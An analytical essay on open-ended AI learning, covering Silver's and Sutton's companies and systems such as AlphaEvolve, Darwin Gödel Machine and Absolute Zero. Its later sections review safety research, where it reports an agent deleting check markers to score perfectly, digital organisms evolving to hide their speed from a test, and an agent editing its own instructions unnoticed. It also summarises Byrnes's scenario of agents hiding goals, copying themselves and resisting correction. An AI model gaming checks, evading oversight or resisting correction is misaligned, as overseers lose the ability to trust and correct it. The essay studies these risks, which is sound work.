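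Sutton is too quick to equate a small program with a small world. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid on which cells switch on and off, fit in a few lines, but the grid can carry out any computation. A simulated world could likewise run on simple rules and still be far too big for its agents to model fully. Agents there could not learn about French grammar or how motors wear out in our world, but they might learn how to learn. Whether that ability would carry over to our world is the transfer problem again.

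The hypothesis also offers more explanation of why an agent should keep learning than of how much it loses by stopping. Models with frozen weights now complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, partly because they can take notes and use a lot of recent text as context. Sutton estimates that the skilful use of language is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. METR's results suggest that this part can accomplish a lot, at least in work that people do on computers.

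### Human text as a fossil fuel

In an interview with WIRED in April 2026, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel. The comparison fits in one respect, because text took a very long time to build up and gives its users a great deal for very little effort. Silver's deeper complaint is that a system supplied with what humans already know does not show how AI could learn for itself. Harris heard him make this complaint in Heidelberg in 2025, where Silver played a video of a baby picking up toys, turning them over and putting them down.

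Defenders of agent worlds can claim some credit for language models, because human text is the record of an open-ended process that ran for thousands of years with people as its agents. But the record is incomplete. People publish the experiment that worked far more often than the 50 that failed, so a model's training text mostly covers discoveries and seldom the months of confusion before them. This might explain why METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. It might equally be that nobody can check such designs automatically, so developers have not been able to train models on them. Giving models the notes from failed projects should help if the first explanation is right, but make little difference if the second is.

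Unlike fuel, human text isn't used up when a model learns from it. Developers have also improved models through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without giving up human text. Someone who agrees with Silver that text will run out could still train a model on it first.

### Two companies that learn from experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans for its agent to learn everything "in a world built to teach it", as its investors Huang and Lin put it. They hope the agent will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company aims to build an endlessly learning superintelligence.

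Of all the companies now building AI, David Silver's is taking the approach closest to an agent world, and it has the money for a serious attempt. According to Kahn, it raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 at a valuation of 5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), which invests for the British government, backed it to build systems that go beyond the limits of human-generated data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

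Its staff also know the earlier attempts. Wojciech Czarnecki, a cofounder, worked on XLand. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, led a DeepMind project in which a program discovered a learning rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari games. Discovering learning rules is the second of Clune's three pillars, and a world built to teach agents would fall under the third.

A system that starts without text has to learn everything from experience. To rediscover language, it needs other agents with something to tell it, and the most advanced result from worlds of this kind so far is the rudimentary communication in JaxLife. The funding will at least help to show whether earlier worlds were too small. It will help less in explaining where goals come from if, as Kahn describes the method, the people training the system set its reward.

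Sutton supervised Silver's doctorate and wrote with him about learning from experience, but his own company is taking a different route from Silver's. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns while it runs, from a single stream of experience, and forms its own abstractions to plan with. If the big world hypothesis is right about simulators, Ineffable's agents will master a world much smaller than ours and will still have to learn about ours afterwards.

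Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because just storing a trillion numbers would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. The founders plan to keep the team very small at first.

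Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks the large laboratories cannot accept that because they have products to sell. He may be right, since neural networks trailed other methods for decades, but a mistaken approach would also produce poor results. Continual learning without forgetting is a better test than waiting, because Oak Lab could demonstrate it on a modest network long before it built a complete mind.

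### Open-ended search with an external check

Some ideas from this field have already produced useful results, though not in agent worlds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier candidates from its collection, asks a language model to improve on them, scores the results and adds the promising ones to the collection. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

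*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune also worked on, applies the idea to an agent that writes software. The agent edits its own program, but the language model inside it never changes. The system tests each new version on real programming problems and archives every version that still works, including ones that score worse than their parents. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Without the archive, when each version could build only on the latest one, the best agent reached 23 per cent. This is good evidence for keeping stepping stones, although each run was too expensive to repeat many times.

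*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an agent that chooses its own goals. One language model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it might have to work out what a short program will print, or what input would produce a given output. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the program and settles whether the answer is right. The model earns a reward for each correct solution, and for each puzzle it invents it earns

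reward = 0 if every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 − the share of attempts that succeed

A puzzle scores 0 if the model solves it every time, 0.5 if it solves it half the time, and 0.875 if it solves it once in eight attempts. The model therefore practises at the edge of its ability, as a progress-driven forager would. A version with seven billion parameters improved by about ten percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics, using no puzzles written by people for that stage of training. It improved more in mathematics than in programming, so the practice transferred beyond programming.

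All three systems start from language models and so depend on human text, but they still avoid several of the problems of agent worlds. The space of possible programs does not run out, and a program that works in training works just as well outside it. Most importantly, a computer can check success in seconds, even if nobody predicted what the search would find.

The check has to measure the right thing, though. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine had to stop agents from pretending to have used their tools. One version scored perfectly by deleting the markers that the check used to detect this. In worlds without a reward, the check is survival, which is harder to cheat because a creature that runs out of energy dies. But survival is all it measures, so a forager that has learned one safe route between food and water passes every day.

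## Safety when designers do not choose the goals

If agents develop their own goals inside a simulated world, nobody has chosen those goals, and the people who run the simulation may not know what they are. This matters little while the agents only forage, but an agent as capable as a person might keep its goals after its developers deploy it outside the simulation, and use what it had learned to pursue them. Designing a reward does not remove this concern, because an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designer meant to reward.

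### Loopholes in simulated worlds

Evolving programs often succeed in ways their designers never intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 examples from the researchers who ran the experiments. In 1997, one researcher evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it partly on how little strain the landing caused. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number representing it grew too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

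In another case, Charles Ofria, who also worked on the Avida experiments, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. As a kind of safety check, his program measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

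Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main world. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still speed up afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main world and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

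Ofria's test removed the organisms that revealed their speed, so the only fast ones left were those that hid it. None of them intended to deceive him. Any test that decides which agents survive can have this effect. The collection cannot show how often it happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions. Most of these exploits would also be useless outside the simulator. An agent that stays skilful in a new setting but uses its skills for the wrong purpose is more worrying.

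### The right skills and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of such agents. In one video game, an agent earned 10 points only for reaching a coin. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, heading for the end of the level had earned the same reward as heading for the coin, so the reward did not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

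A second experiment gives some evidence that agents can keep pursuing a sub-goal after it stops serving the reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues did not train the agent further in the new mazes, and the habit might have faded quickly if they had.

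To count as goal misgeneralisation, the behaviour has to look purposeful. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first is that it pursues some reward R:

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is how plausible R was as a goal beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would take this path. The probability under the second explanation is a similar average over policies that pursue no goal. Suppose a forager on an open six-by-six grid walks five squares east along the edge to a corner. If it chose one of four directions at random at each step, the chance of this path would be 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If it walked straight to a target equally likely to be any of the 36 squares, the chance would be 1 in 36, about 28 times higher. If the food is somewhere else, the forager seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

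Researchers have since found a partial remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average score with training for the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place. An agent that always runs right still averages at least 9.99 points out of 10, so correcting it would raise the average by at most 0.01 points. Its regret on the unusual level can be 10 points, so training on regret would concentrate on that level. In grid worlds, methods that choose levels by regret were more robust than random choice, though they did not always find the right policy.

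This remedy requires a reward set by the designer, because regret is a shortfall in reward. A world where agents only survive and reproduce has no such reward, so designers cannot calculate regret.

### Three sets of incentives

A designer who sets only the conditions for survival has even less direct influence on what agents want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the experimenter hopes for (the ideal objective), what the program favours (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). For example, a designer might hope for a safe general intelligence, write a program that favours agents that leave copies of themselves, and end up with agents that seek food. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives are usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, but in an agent world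 they are a guess about which conditions will eventually produce it.

Human evolution had gaps at both levels. Evolution selected for reproduction, not directly for intelligence, but it produced intelligent people, many of whom use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think this second gap has been mostly good, because justice, creativity and deep thought would suffer if everyone cared only about having descendants. So designers might sometimes want agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. But people are judging this outcome by their own values, and someone who ran an agent world might not like what its agents came to value.

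The paper offers few firm recommendations, but it suggests experiments on several open problems:

| Problem | Suggested experiment |
|---|---|
| Predicting what a world will produce | Run a world for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random events |
| Steering it | Train a controller that sets a world's incentives so that its agents meet a fully specified aim |
| Understanding its agents | Apply existing tools for analysing neural networks to agents from such worlds |
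| Finding useful agents without first creating dangerous ones | Collect as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall |
| Moving agents out of the simulator | Train them in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one |

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape a creature that evolution has produced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads brought to Australia did great damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced, but nobody did so for the toads, which is closer to how a world without a reward works.

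Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, extend the list. This position paper, originally titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, adds that such systems may waste computing power, produce results that nobody can trace or reproduce, and invent things faster than society can absorb them. It also argues that a safety check can go out of date. Let M be what an overseer knows at time t, and h(A) the harm that a future product A of the system would do. The estimated risk is

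R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

The system may pass a safety check because the risk from its next products is acceptably low, but later produce something too risky. Checks would therefore have to continue for as long as the system runs.

That conclusion is sensible, but unpredictability alone does not make a system dangerous. The drifting speck of dust also meets the definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues adopt, and it is harmless. They acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not determine whether a system stays aligned with human values. Their real-world cases involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on its user's behalf. According to one report, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md, the same kind of file that gave Eko its personality, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. The case shows how an agent that can edit its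 own instructions may drift from what its user wanted, but it doesn't show that endless novelty was the cause.

Sheth and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, confinement to a sandbox while oversight improves, and limits on how much each new product may differ from earlier ones. Supporters of open-endedness accept much of this. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but they treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any system worth building.

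### Experience without human habits

A designed reward gives more control than survival alone, but Steven Byrnes argues in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that nobody knows how to write a safe one for a very capable agent. He is responding to Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that a network adjusts in response to user feedback. He agrees with them that agents could become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, but he objects that adjusting the rewards does not help if every reward the network can choose from would make a powerful agent dangerous.

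Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by watching for it and changing the reward or the training world, much as Ofria kept changing his test. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well enough will treat the developers' next correction as an obstacle. It might hide what it wants, gather resources and copy itself to other computers before anyone tries to change it.

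A flaw in the agent's estimates could be enough to make it rewrite its own reward, because the reward corrects those estimates only after the agent has acted. A forager that walks to the wrong corner will find no food and soon correct its estimate, but for an agent that has already rewritten its reward, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Acting on learned judgment instead of the reward is good for these people, but a programmer who had written their reward would have lost control over what they did.

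Byrnes also expects such agents to be indifferent to people by default. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns where to get ice cream and what the man wants, but it does not start to care whether he gets any. Most people have innate social drives that make them want to fit in and be liked, and nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward. Language models instead get much of their considerate behaviour by imitating human text. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Imitation does not guarantee considerate behaviour, since some of the simulated towns run by Akkil and colleagues ended in violence. But an agent that learns everything from experience would lack even this influence, unless its world or reward supplied something similar.

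The argument is based on reasoning about how learning algorithms work, and no existing agent trained this way is capable enough to test it. One reader replied that before developers can build extremely capable systems, they may have to solve reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer did not intend. If so, they would have better tools by the time they needed them. Byrnes himself thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because some clever and ambitious people are also kind.

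### Learning to share a goal

Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, hopes that agents can learn to care about others by living with them. Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts two ways of aligning an AI with people. In hierarchical alignment, the AI obeys a person or a set of rules. In organic alignment, members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing, as cells do in a body. Softmax argues that obedience fails whenever the person or rule in charge is wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter, so control would work worst on the strong systems that need it most.

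Byrnes would agree that control weakens as agents get stronger. But the argument does not show that a stronger agent's goals will be better than its supervisor's. For example, an agent may know far more than a person about building dams and still be wrong to flood a valley.

Softmax's method starts with reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds, where small groups of agents learn to work together. Each successful group is then supposed to act as a single, more capable agent. These larger agents learn to cooperate, and the process repeats until the agents can join groups that include people. In CogsGuard, one of Softmax's games, agents divide the work among four roles, including miners, who supply resources, and aligners, who use them to capture territory. No role can succeed alone, and agents earn reward at every step in proportion to the territory they control. The agents learn teamwork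 this way, but the designers still chose the shared goal by rewarding it.

A second game, Softmax's *Ledger*, tests reputation. Eight agents run by language models meet in pairs over 14 rounds, so each meets every other twice. They keep the same public names throughout, and everyone can see their past moves, so an agent that cheats one partner risks losing the trust of later partners. An agent may cooperate because it values the group or because its record is public, and its moves during the tournament may look the same either way.

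By late 2026, Softmax had built public leagues for games like these and given talks on its method. But its list of essays and research included no experimental paper of its own, so outsiders could not yet judge whether its agents learn to share goals. *Red Button, Blue Button* (2026), an essay by Yatharth Agarwal for Softmax, proposes training agents to reason about one another and find forms of cooperation that last even when cheating is tempting, but it reports no results. Agarwal also concedes that groups can go badly wrong, as cancer and slavery show, and that competing AI agents might learn to hide their motives faster.

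*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis et al., 2026) gives better evidence that social training can produce cooperation. Its agents learned to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning with a varied set of partners, without being rewarded for the good of the group. But cooperation among AI agents can be bad for people. For example, pricing programs that learn to cooperate can keep prices high for customers.

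### When one side no longer needs the other

Cooperation that pays between equals may stop paying when one side becomes much stronger. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each whenever they trade. If one seizes the other's goods, it gets 5 points that round, but the victim refuses to trade again and the thief earns only 1 point in every later round. With each round worth 0.9 times the one before:

- Trading forever is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 30.
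- Seizing the goods once is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 1 + … = 14.
- Seizing them every round, from a victim too weak to refuse, is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9² × 5 + … = 50.

A selfish agent would trade with an equal but rob a much weaker partner, even if it had always cooperated before. Byrnes gives the example of European settlers in the Americas, who could have profited from trade with Native Americans but gained more by taking their land and labour. The XLand agents that dominated less experienced opponents in the game of chicken are weak evidence of the same pattern.

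Softmax can reply that this calculation assumes selfish agents, whereas organically aligned ones would value the group for its own sake. Cells in a body cooperate despite large differences in what they can do, but they carry nearly the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only if the whole body reproduces. Humans and AI agents would have no such tie. Softmax could test its claim by training agents to cooperate as equals, then making one so powerful that the others could neither punish it nor offer it anything. If that agent kept sharing, it would be good evidence for organic alignment, especially if the sharing continued as the agent learned more.

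### Altruism tests in a closed world

Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes a much more elaborate version of such a test. It suggests designing agents that learn what others value, or that try to increase others' empowerment, much as Shah and colleagues made one pendulum help another, and raising them in closed simulated worlds. Panels of human judges would watch the agents in situations where one agent's interests conflict with those of others, inspect their thoughts, and score their altruism. The agents would not know about the judges or receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

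The most promising agents would live in a world where they competed for power until one of them won. Magic in that world would then let the winner either die and bring every other agent back to life with lasting power, or rule forever while the others stayed dead. The researchers could also copy the losers out of the simulation, show them several finished worlds and ask which one they would like to live in. Designs that did well would go on to harder tests, and the researchers would improve or drop the others. Cannell expects scores to vary, since even altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. Each design would therefore need many tests.

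Agents may behave differently if they infer that someone is testing them. Cannell proposes giving them no knowledge of computers or simulations, so that they would probably never suspect a test. But Ofria's organisms passed his test without suspecting anything. Hiding the scores from the agents does not fully solve this problem, because the researchers still use the scores to decide which designs to keep.

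Suppose one design in 100 produces agents that are altruistic everywhere, and 5 per cent of the others produce agents that are altruistic only in worlds like the test. About six designs in 100 would then pass, and only one of those six, or 17 per cent, would be safe. A second, equally strict test with unrelated weaknesses would raise the safe share to 80 per cent. If the same unsafe agents passed both tests, the share would stay at 17 per cent.

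Keeping agents ignorant also rules out training them on most human text. That text describes simulations and safety tests, so a model trained on it may work out that it is in one, as some early Eko agents did. Cannell's method therefore suits agents that develop without such text, but none of those is yet capable enough to understand the final choice.
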